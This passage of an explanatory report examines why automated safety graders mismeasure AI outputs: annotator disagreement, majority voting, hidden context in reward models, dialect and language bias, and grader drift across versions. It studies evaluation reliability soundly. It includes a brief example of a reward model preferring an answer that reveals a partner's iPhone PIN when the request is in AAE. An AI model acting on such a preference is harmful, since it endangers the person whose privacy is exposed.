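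Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the DICES conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Using the experts' labels instead of the crowd's would therefore raise the reported harm rate by 26 percentage points, with no change in the chatbot.

Demographics seem to explain annotators' disagreements better for some material than for others. Xu and colleagues found only a weak demographic signal in DICES, but a strong one, especially for age, in a larger set of toxicity ratings. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied harm ratings for AI-generated images and concluded that demographics were a crucial proxy for differing viewpoints.

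Li and colleagues had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and recorded the raters' demographic traits, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variance in ratings, while the raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact.

This is compatible with the correlation of −0.51 (26% of the variance) that Sap and colleagues found. They averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, so nearly all the variation left to explain was between people. Li and colleagues analysed individual ratings of requests that they had deliberately varied from harmless to clearly harmful, and most of that variation comes from the requests. A trait can explain little of the variation in such an analysis and still determine the ratings in many close cases.

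The direction of the effects also changes with the material. Liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings than conservative ones in *PluriHarms*, but conservative annotators gave lower ratings to the anti-Black posts. A builder therefore can't correct for the politics of an annotator pool by shifting all its labels in one direction.

Language models also disagree when they replace human annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of LLM annotators on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of samples. The paper estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This assumes that people would disagree at least as much as the models did, which the paper infers from earlier work rather than from new human labels.

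### What a majority vote discards

Suppose annotators split 95 to 5 on half the items in a test set and 60 to 40 on the other half. A grader that always gives the majority label scores 100% against majority labels. Against the label of one randomly chosen annotator per item, it scores an average of 95% on the first half and 60% on the second, or 77.5% overall. No grader that gives one label per item can average higher, because any other label would match fewer annotators.

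Scoring against majority labels also counts a mistake that nearly every annotator would reject the same as one that many would share. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of items on which annotators split 95 to 5 and 60 to 40. A grader that gets every 95-to-5 item right and every 60-to-40 item wrong scores 50% against majority labels and matches a random annotator 67.5% of the time. A grader that makes the opposite errors also scores 50%, but it matches a random annotator only 32.5% of the time, because it disagrees with nearly everyone on the clear cases.

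The stored label may not match most people's view. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If 60% of a population would call a reply harmful, the majority vote of a random panel of five will be "harmless" about 32% of the time. Two teams using separate panels of this kind would store different labels for 43% of such replies. If the population splits 95 to 5, a panel of five will choose the minority label only about 0.1% of the time.

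### Scoring a grader against individual people

The 77.5% in the example is calculated as if every label were a settled opinion, although some of the dissenting labels will be slips. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues devised the disagreement deconvolution to remove the slips and keep the opinions. They want to compare the grader with each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

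The method begins with the rate r at which people contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. If each answer has a probability q of departing from the person's primary label, two answers differ when exactly one of them departs, so

r = 2q(1 − q), which gives q = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

For the closely divided comments in Jigsaw's data, r was 0.291, so q is about 0.18. With two possible labels, an observed share p then becomes

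p* = (p − q) / (1 − 2q).

A 60-to-40 split becomes roughly 65 to 35. If the minority's share is smaller than q, the method treats all the minority labels as noise and the comment becomes unanimous. The researchers estimate q separately for comments with different levels of disagreement, draw about ten labels per comment from the corrected shares, and calculate the usual metrics on those labels.

They first tried this on an imaginary perfect grader that always gives the majority label. On Jigsaw's data, its ROC AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen toxic item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork) fell from 1.0 to 0.73. Its sensitivity fell to 49%, because about half of the "toxic" judgements, even after the correction for slips, were about comments that the majority called harmless. The AUC of a real model built to a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition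 fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

The perfect grader lost much less accuracy on tasks with less room for opinion. It was still 99.7% accurate at deciding which meaning of a word a sentence used, but 62.6% accurate at judging the credibility of news articles.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues call the perfect grader's results the best that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of AUC. A grader that returned the share of annotators who object could rank items more finely than one that returns only yes or no. In a test set with equal numbers of items that 95%, 60%, 40% and 5% of annotators call toxic, the yes-or-no grader has an AUC of 0.78 and the share-based grader has 0.86. The real model may therefore have more room to improve than its AUC of 0.73 suggests.

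The correction is also incomplete. The team tested it on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, since repeated labels give a good idea of a person's primary label. It moved the estimated accuracy 27% closer to the value calculated from those labels, and the AUC 36% closer. The method assumes that a person who wavers has one real opinion, but they might accept either label. I would treat the adjusted figures as rough estimates, but the drop from 0.97 is too large for the method's details to explain.

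### Reward models and hidden context

Reward models lose the same information less visibly. A 60-to-40 split gives the same reward gap of 0.41 whether everyone has a weak preference or two camps firmly disagree, and if each annotator compares the pair only once, the data are identical. Having each annotator compare the pair again would separate the two cases, because people who each pick the more popular response 60% of the time would contradict themselves 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while people in firm camps never would.

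Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the training data, such as their values or expertise. They prove that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning combines different groups' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

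Suppose a chatbot can answer a risky question fully, answer it cautiously or refuse. Fifty-five percent of annotators rank the responses in that order, and the other 45% put the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. The full answer beats each alternative 55% of the time. The cautious answer beats the full one 45% of the time and the refusal 100% of the time, an average of 72.5%. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model ranks the cautious answer first, although most annotators prefer the full one.

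That may well be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose it. If the builders had left refusals out of the comparisons, the full answer would have scored highest. So the relative scores of two responses can depend on which other responses were in the training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, which can at least reveal that people disagree about a response.

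### Rival ways to handle disagreement

The most obvious remedy is a stricter rubric. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a single view set by the rubric. They recommend that builders choose one and state their choice. Under a prescriptive rubric, disagreement is a sign that an annotator made a mistake or that the rubric needs work, so builders have good reason to reduce it.

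Having annotators follow a rubric works only as well as the rubric. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues cite one study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement, and another in which expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum disagreed with one another on 29% of removed posts. A long rubric with rulings on hard cases could do better, but the labels would then reflect the judgement of whoever wrote it. That is fine if the published score is labelled "violates this company's policy", but misleading if it is labelled "harmful".

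Builders can instead train a grader to predict each annotator's label separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built such a model, in which all the predictions share one representation of the text. On seven yes-or-no classification tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained on merged labels, and its uncertainty corresponded more closely to disagreement among the annotators.

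*PluriHarms* also supports modelling individuals. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's ratings for new requests were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average. With the group's average ratings as examples, they were off by about 25, hardly better than with no examples. But 20 points is still a large error, and few projects can collect 100 ratings from every person they want to represent. A safety score also has to combine the individual predictions, and taking a simple majority would again leave out the minority's judgement.

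Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) address that last step in *Jury Learning*. They object that majority voting overrides minority groups' labels without anyone having decided that it should. In their approach, the user chooses which people or groups sit on a jury, and in what proportion, and the model predicts how the jurors would vote. Suppose a group makes up 13% of annotators and all of them find a comment toxic. Under a majority vote, about 43% of the other annotators would have to agree for the comment to count as toxic. On a jury of twelve with six seats for the group, only one other juror would have to agree.

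A jury makes the choice of judges visible, which is clearly better than leaving it to whoever happened to be recruited. But the method doesn't determine which jury is right, and a developer could pick a lenient one. Allotting the seats well is also hard. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that allotting them by race would do little to balance the jurors' beliefs.

Another option is to publish the distribution of annotators' judgements. A developer could report that nearly all annotators found 2% of outputs harmful and that they disagreed about a further 9%. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues point out that a moderation system must eventually keep or remove a comment, so even if it predicts the split perfectly, some people will reject its decision. This is a strong objection for moderation, but it is weak for safety scores because a published measurement doesn't have to reduce each output to a verdict.

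The main drawback of using the distribution of ratings is that it requires many raters. If 60% of raters would object to an output, an estimate of that share from five raters has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the 104 raters in DICES. The distribution also describes only the people in the pool, and it counts objections without measuring how serious the harm would be.

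The remaining approach is to keep only the cases on which people agree. Artificial Analysis does this at the level of topics by limiting its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues object that this removes the hardest items from the test while users still encounter them. They cite a study of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of annotators labelled 5% as hate speech, but the label was unanimous for only 1.3%. Keeping only unanimous labels would therefore remove about three quarters of the tweets that a majority considered hate speech.

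*TASTE* raised agreement between annotators partly by discarding their less confident judgements. Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do. At first, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68%, which Baig and colleagues credit to two design choices. Researchers discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores, and the team kept only judgements made with "strong" confidence. Discussion alone was not enough, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards.

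The team then required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of them.

Each label in this filtered set is the preference of one confident researcher. Only six of the ten researchers who took part supplied any of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. On 16 of the pairs left after filtering, most of the other researchers who expressed a preference disagreed with the label. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the ten researchers may not represent the field.

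Filtering also narrows what the labels measure. Removing misreadings helps, but researchers disagree on many pairs because they expect different results or have different priorities, and weighing such things is a large part of research judgement. The remaining pairs mostly test the ability to recognise a big difference in quality that a confident expert has seen. In the earlier test-set example, dropping the 60-to-40 items would raise the best possible match with a random annotator from 77.5% to 95% without any improvement in the grader.

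## Do graders score dialects, identities and languages unequally?

Graders often give a text a worse score because of its dialect or language, or because it names a particular group, even when the content is harmless. Early toxicity classifiers were consistently biased against African American English (AAE) and words such as "gay". Newer reward models also score dialects differently, but the dialect they favour depends on the model, the topic and how researchers test them.

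### How a harmless word comes to raise the score

One cause is mislabelling. An annotator who doesn't speak AAE may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. If this happens often, the classifier learns to associate AAE spelling and vocabulary with offence, and it then flags harmless AAE texts that no annotator has seen.

A classifier can also learn a false association from labels that are all correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happened with a toxicity classifier trained at Jigsaw on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 9.6%, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The training set had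 too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn to tell them from toxic ones, and it gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists another possible cause, the demographic make-up of the commenters.

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all ___" (toxic). For each term t they calculated the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, or 1 minus specificity. They then added up the differences from the overall rate:

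Σ |FPR − FPR_t|.

The total is zero if the classifier makes false alarms equally often for every term. The team added 4,620 passages to the training data from Wikipedia articles that used the most affected terms harmlessly, which cut the total by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. These figures presumably add up the ten copies of each model that the team trained, because about 50 terms can't produce a total above 50 in one model. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 11. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not help, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms, not the extra text.

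The classifier's AUC on ordinary comments was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after it, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the bias or the repair.

### AAE and the early classifiers

Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English (AAE) understand as equally harmless, a score of 95%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and examines two sets of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. A separate program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be AAE. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set, of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger set, of about 100,000.

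Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors on AAE and White-aligned English, their term for wording typical of white Americans. The last column shows how often the classifier applied the label to tweets that annotators had not given that label.

| Training set and label | Dialect | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, "offensive" | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
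| Smaller set, "offensive" | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Larger set, "abusive" | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Larger set, "abusive" | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The classifier from the smaller set was more accurate on AAE, but it flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive. Its accuracy was probably higher because annotators had called most of the AAE tweets in that set offensive, so a classifier that flags nearly all AAE will usually agree with them. The real false-positive rate may be higher, since some of the AAE tweets that annotators called offensive were probably harmless.

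Equal accuracy across dialects can hide unequal errors. In an invented example, a grader reads 1,000 replies in each of two dialects, 200 of them harmful, and grades 90% correctly in both.

| | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 20 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 10% |
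| Reported harm rate | 14% | 26% |

The grader makes 100 mistakes in each dialect, but most are missed harms in standard English and false alarms in AAE. It is four times as likely to flag a harmless reply in AAE as in standard English. The true harm rate is 20% in both dialects, but the reported rate is nearly twice as high in AAE.

The bias also varies with the collection of text. In the two hate speech datasets, Perspective's toxicity score had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with the probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE). In 100,000 random tweets from a general collection, the correlation was only 0.06.

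Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew the dialect. Three separate groups read the same 1,351 tweets and said whether each was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race.

Annotators given no hint about dialect or race answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. That share fell to 33.1% when they saw the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. Annotators who saw the likely race were also less likely to find AAE tweets offensive themselves (18.0%, against 26.9% without a hint).

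The instructions for both hints told annotators that certain words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them. This may have helped some annotators understand the tweets better, while others may have just followed the suggestion. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement would carry over to a grader.

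These classifiers were small networks that predate the language models behind today's graders, and nobody should apply their error rates to a current system.

### The matched-pair test

Comparing ordinary AAE tweets with ordinary tweets in standard English works only if neither group is really more toxic. Researchers can avoid that assumption by scoring the same content in both dialects. For each pair i they calculate the gap

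g_i = r(standard) − r(dialect),

where r is the grader's score. If the grader responds only to meaning, the expected gap is zero. Dividing the average gap by its standard error, s/√n, shows whether chance could explain it. With 400 pairs, an average gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.075 and the ratio is 2.7. Chance alone would rarely produce a ratio beyond 2 in either direction.

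If the grader returns verdicts, only the pairs whose two versions get different verdicts help show whether it is biased. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs it flags only the AAE version 30 times and only the standard version 10 times. An unbiased grader would split those 40 pairs at least that unevenly about 0.2% of the time.

The test's reliability depends on how accurate the paired texts are. Researchers often make the dialect versions with a program that applies grammatical rules, and speakers of African American English (AAE) found each of ten such rules acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. If each change had a 91.4% chance of being acceptable, a text with five independent changes would be free of errors only about 64% of the time. A grader that gives lower scores to texts with errors may be reacting to the errors rather than to AAE.

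People can write more natural pairs than rules can, but the meaning may shift. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a language model to measure similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. Rule-made pairs scored above 0.98, and human-written pairs of tweets scored 0.92. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, so the paired tweets clearly match in meaning, but perhaps not in tone.

Whether scores should be equal across dialects also depends on what they are meant to measure. If a score predicts how many readers will object, and more readers do object to the African American English version of a text, then a higher score for that version is accurate. The higher score is an error only if it is meant to measure harm or intent, which do not depend on dialect.

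### Reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public test in which each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. After a program rewrote the items in African American English (AAE), all 17 models picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

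Some of the new mistakes concerned safety. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also checked whether the models gave lower rewards to AAE in general. On the rule-made texts, all 17 models favoured standard English, with gaps of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs with human translations, mostly tweets, six models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two favoured neither. The rule-made AAE may have lost reward because it was awkward. The results on the human translations are also inconclusive, because the tweets had no request attached, unlike the texts a reward model normally scores. A test with equally awkward standard English would help show whether awkwardness explains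 the gaps on the rule-made texts.

When the request was in AAE generated by rules, all 17 models rewarded answers in standard English more highly than answers in AAE. People disagree about whether this is a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Yang tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both dialects, with the same correct answer in each. Eight models gave the two dialects significantly different scores on average, but which dialect scored higher depended on the topic.

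| Topic | Average gap (positive favours standard English) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The averages also combine models whose rewards have very different scales, so a few models can dominate them.

The favoured dialect also changed with the underlying language model. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B favoured standard English by 0.41. Another from the same provider, built on Meta's instruction-tuned version, favoured AAE by 0.19.

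Yang varied the dialect of the problem and kept the answer fixed, so the gaps are between scores for different requests. Reward models learn only from differences between answers to the same request, so these gaps need not affect which answer scores highest. They do matter when someone averages raw rewards across requests or applies one threshold to all of them.

Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gaps. Yang had the models score single tokens (words or word fragments) as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. In nine of the ten models, tokens found only in the AAE texts scored higher than tokens found only in the standard ones, even though some of these models penalised whole problems in AAE. The comparison is odd because the standard-only tokens include "Calculate" and "regardless", which are poor answers to that question. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a developer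 could remove the bias by adjusting the scores of individual AAE words.

There is less evidence on LLM judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, answered 91.1% of Yang's problems correctly in standard English and 88.0% in AAE. These results measure problem solving rather than harm judgments, but a judge that misunderstands more AAE requests will probably misjudge more of the replies to them.

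### Why an unstable bias is harder to correct

If a grader always scored African American English (AAE) 0.2 too low, a developer could measure the gap on matched pairs and add 0.2 to the score of every AAE text, provided they knew which texts were AAE.

No single correction to the AAE scores removes Yang's gaps for both algorithms and planning. In a test set with equal numbers of both, the average gap is 0.145. Adding 0.145 to the AAE scores leaves them 0.285 too low on algorithms and makes them 0.285 too high on planning. If a quarter of the problems concern algorithms and the rest planning, the average gap is almost zero. The grader would then pass a matched-pair test on the whole set while still scoring AAE too low on algorithms and too high on planning.

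A correction designed for one grader can also increase the bias of a later one. If a developer added 0.41 to AAE scores to correct the reward model built on base Llama, and kept doing so after switching to the one built on instruction-tuned Llama, the second model's gap in favour of AAE would grow from 0.19 to 0.60.

### Other languages

A modest gap in Perspective's scores between languages can greatly change how many tweets are removed. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085, while Italian tweets scored almost the same as their translations. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many of the German originals as of the English versions.

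The team translated Italian tweets into both German and English to check whether machine translation might have softened the insults, and the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher. More than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries were one of only ten values, identical to eight decimal places, which looks much more like a technical fault than a judgement about German. The team could not trace it to particular words or to letters such as ä and ö.

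This fault could have affected published comparisons between countries. Nogara and colleagues mention a study that used Perspective to score QAnon conspiracy messages on Telegram and found German messages more toxic than English ones.

In Hindi, Perspective could make the opposite error and give abuse a low toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues cite an example from *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), Perspective also gave low scores to "presstitute", an Indian insult that combines "press" and "prostitute", and high scores to harmless text containing "muslim" or "hindu". A few words can't establish the average error in Hindi, but they show that a chatbot could insult people in Hindi and still get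 a good toxicity score. This error is easier to overlook than a false alarm because nobody receives a flag to check.

### What detoxification did to AAE

Developers have also used toxicity labels to change what language models write, and the labels' bias then affects the models themselves. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One method trained it further on non-toxic comments. Two steered its word choice as it wrote, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

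The researchers measured the damage from detoxification with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if 20 tokens were equally likely. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With the other method, the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of detoxification.

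Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the original and detoxified models for 50 AAE prompts and 50 White-aligned ones. Detoxification reduced toxicity, but it lowered the quality of the writing more on AAE prompts, where the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Some of the damage came from training on news-site comments and testing on tweets, but that mismatch alone would not explain why AAE tweets fared so much worse than White-aligned versions of the same tweets. Xu and colleagues also used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless, so the test may have understated the damage if Perspective wrongly excluded harmless AAE tweets. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the figure of 400 is evidence of how the methods fail, not an estimate for systems in use today.

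### Attempts to remove the bias

Dixon and colleagues' remedy worked partly because they could list the affected words, but dialect is harder to isolate. When Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn, almost all the correlations between AAE and toxicity labels remained. The main exception was the "hateful" label in the larger set, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing AAE forms of one racial slur.

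Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation, which costs more, and training methods that tolerate biased labels, though they describe the best such methods as "far from perfect". Mire and colleagues expect more African American English in the training data to help in some settings, but not to remove biases that a language model acquired before its training as a grader.

Language models split African American English into slightly more tokens per word than standard English, which might make it harder to process. Yang tested whether this explains the accuracy gap between the dialects by giving nine models the text one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall, so changing how a trained model splits up words is unlikely to close the gap.

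## What happens to results when the grader changes?

Any measurement of a grader's errors, on dialect or anything else, covers only the version tested. If the grader's owner later retrains it, replaces it or edits its prompt, the same text may get a different score, a change known as grader drift. When different versions of a grader score two models, the gap between the results reflects differences between the versions as well as between the models. Perspective is again the best-documented example of drift.

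### Perspective's scores for the same text

RealToxicityPrompts scored its sentences with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. The dataset was built with 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring the top quarter held only 5,228.

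Many of the biggest changes were plainly corrections. Perspective's score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and its score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some prompts with oddly spelled or compound swear words rose from around 0.2 or lower to well above 0.5. Perspective had probably improved, but any study that compared old scores with new ones was now wrong.

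Within about six months of its launch, HELM's ranking combined results from different versions of the Perspective toxicity classifier, because HELM scored each language model's outputs only once, when the model was added to the benchmark. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored outputs in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of the 37 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and from 35th place to 23rd. A Microsoft model fell two places although its toxic fraction was 9.6% both times. Scores in that part of the table were so close that small changes in the grader could reorder the models. The least toxic models kept their places near the top.

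Detoxification results changed too. The original paper on UDDIA, a method published only a few months before the rescoring, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Rescoring the same text gave 23.6%. A rival method that produced identical text in 2023 would have seemed almost ten points better than UDDIA's published result. Rescoring also made UDDIA look more toxic relative to the other methods than it had before, and DAPT, an older method, look less toxic.

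### Mixing old prompt scores with new output scores

Researchers who use RealToxicityPrompts usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many reuse the prompt scores from the original dataset and send only their model's outputs to the current version of Perspective, so they sort the prompts by one standard of toxicity and score the outputs by another.

Pozzobon and colleagues calculated toxicity results for GPT-3 and four other models in three ways. The first used the published scores for both prompts and outputs. The second replaced only the output scores with the new grader's, as most researchers do, which lowered the reported toxicity. The third replaced the prompt scores too, which raised it again, especially for toxic prompts. Mixing old and new scores therefore made the models look safer than using the new grader for both.

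Sorting alone can have this effect. Suppose the old grader labeled 200 of 1,000 prompts toxic, and the new one labels only 100 of those toxic. The new grader gives outputs an average score of 0.6 for the 100 prompts that are still toxic, 0.3 for the 100 that changed category, and 0.1 for the other 800.

| Prompts sorted by | Average output score, toxic prompts | Average output score, non-toxic prompts |
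|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| New grader | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Both averages are higher in the second row, although every output has the same score in both rows. The outputs for the 100 prompts that changed category scored lower on average than the rest of the toxic group but higher than the group they joined, so moving them raised both averages.

### New versions of LLM judges

Most LLM judges run on a company's servers, and the evaluator requests one by name. The name may refer to a fixed version or be an alias that always points to the latest model, as with OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

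In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) imitated an unannounced update to the judge by scoring about 1,500 chatbot answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which quality the judge rated. Keeping the original model but telling it to grade more strictly lowered scores by up to 0.15, and by up to 0.23 on a set of summaries. A team that watched only the average score would have thought its product had changed.

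Some version changes have much larger effects. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On one small sample, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the papers worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated 12% worth accepting. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. Rerunning either version changed the verdict on only one paper, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close it.

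Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 agreed much better about which papers were stronger. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. That gap arose partly because Opus 5.5 found more to criticise. After another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, the Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Peer review has an unusually vague pass mark. Verdicts on whether a reply contains bomb-making instructions may well change less from one grader to another, but many safety rubrics also require a judge to decide how much harm is too much.

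When a score changes after a judge is upgraded, an evaluator can't assume that the new score is the right one, because an upgraded judge isn't always stricter or more accurate. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 rated the same research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5 did. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran 18 comparisons between a judge and the next model up in its family, and accuracy improved by a statistically robust amount in only two. Both involved replacing the smallest Qwen3 model in the study with the next size up.

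Some developers warn that safety scores from different reports may not be comparable. OpenAI's report *GPT-5.6* warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with any outside its table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* repeats the warning and applies it to scores in earlier reports. Google changed its automated safety evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and the later *Gemini 3.6 Flash* both state that their results are not directly comparable with those in previous model cards.

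OpenAI's table rightly includes figures for earlier models so that readers can compare them. But those figures come from the latest versions of the earlier models, so they may differ from the launch figures because the model, the grader or the test questions changed. Google's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash gives changes relative to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Readers can't add up such changes from several cards to get a long-term trend if Google revised the evaluations between them.

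### When an unchanged judge disagrees with itself

A grader can give different verdicts on the same answers even when its version is pinned. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used a pinned version of GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Repeating the run moved the total by only about one point out of 100, but it changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes between win, tie and loss. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. Editing the grader's prompt could lower the total by about four points.

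Some judges change their verdicts far more often than others when rerun. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, and was about 5% for the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini put the same models in its top places every time, while the least consistent judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari suspects, but did not test, that the cause is how servers group requests, which can alter tiny rounding errors in the calculation.

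Other researchers report very stable totals. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, used the open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B. Over five runs, the benchmark's totals varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 86% and 90% of the items got the same score every time. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of models that handle both images and text, also found that average scores varied very little over three runs. These results fit Yorke's, because averages can stay steady while many individual verdicts change.

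An evaluator who reports an average over thousands of outputs can therefore mostly ignore this noise. It matters more if a single verdict decides whether a person reviews an output. It also matters for measures such as toxicity probability, where one false alarm among a prompt's outputs counts against the whole prompt.

### Separating the grader's change from the model's

Suppose a developer reports that last year's model gave harmful answers to 12% of test requests and this year's model to 8%, but the developer changed graders between the two tests. The new grader flags 7% of last year's saved outputs, so the rate measured by the new grader rose from 7% to 8%.

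| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's outputs | 12% | 7% |
| This year's outputs | not scored | 8% |

The reported change is the sum of a change in the model and a change in the grader:

8 − 12 = (8 − 7) + (7 − 12) = 1 − 5 = −4.

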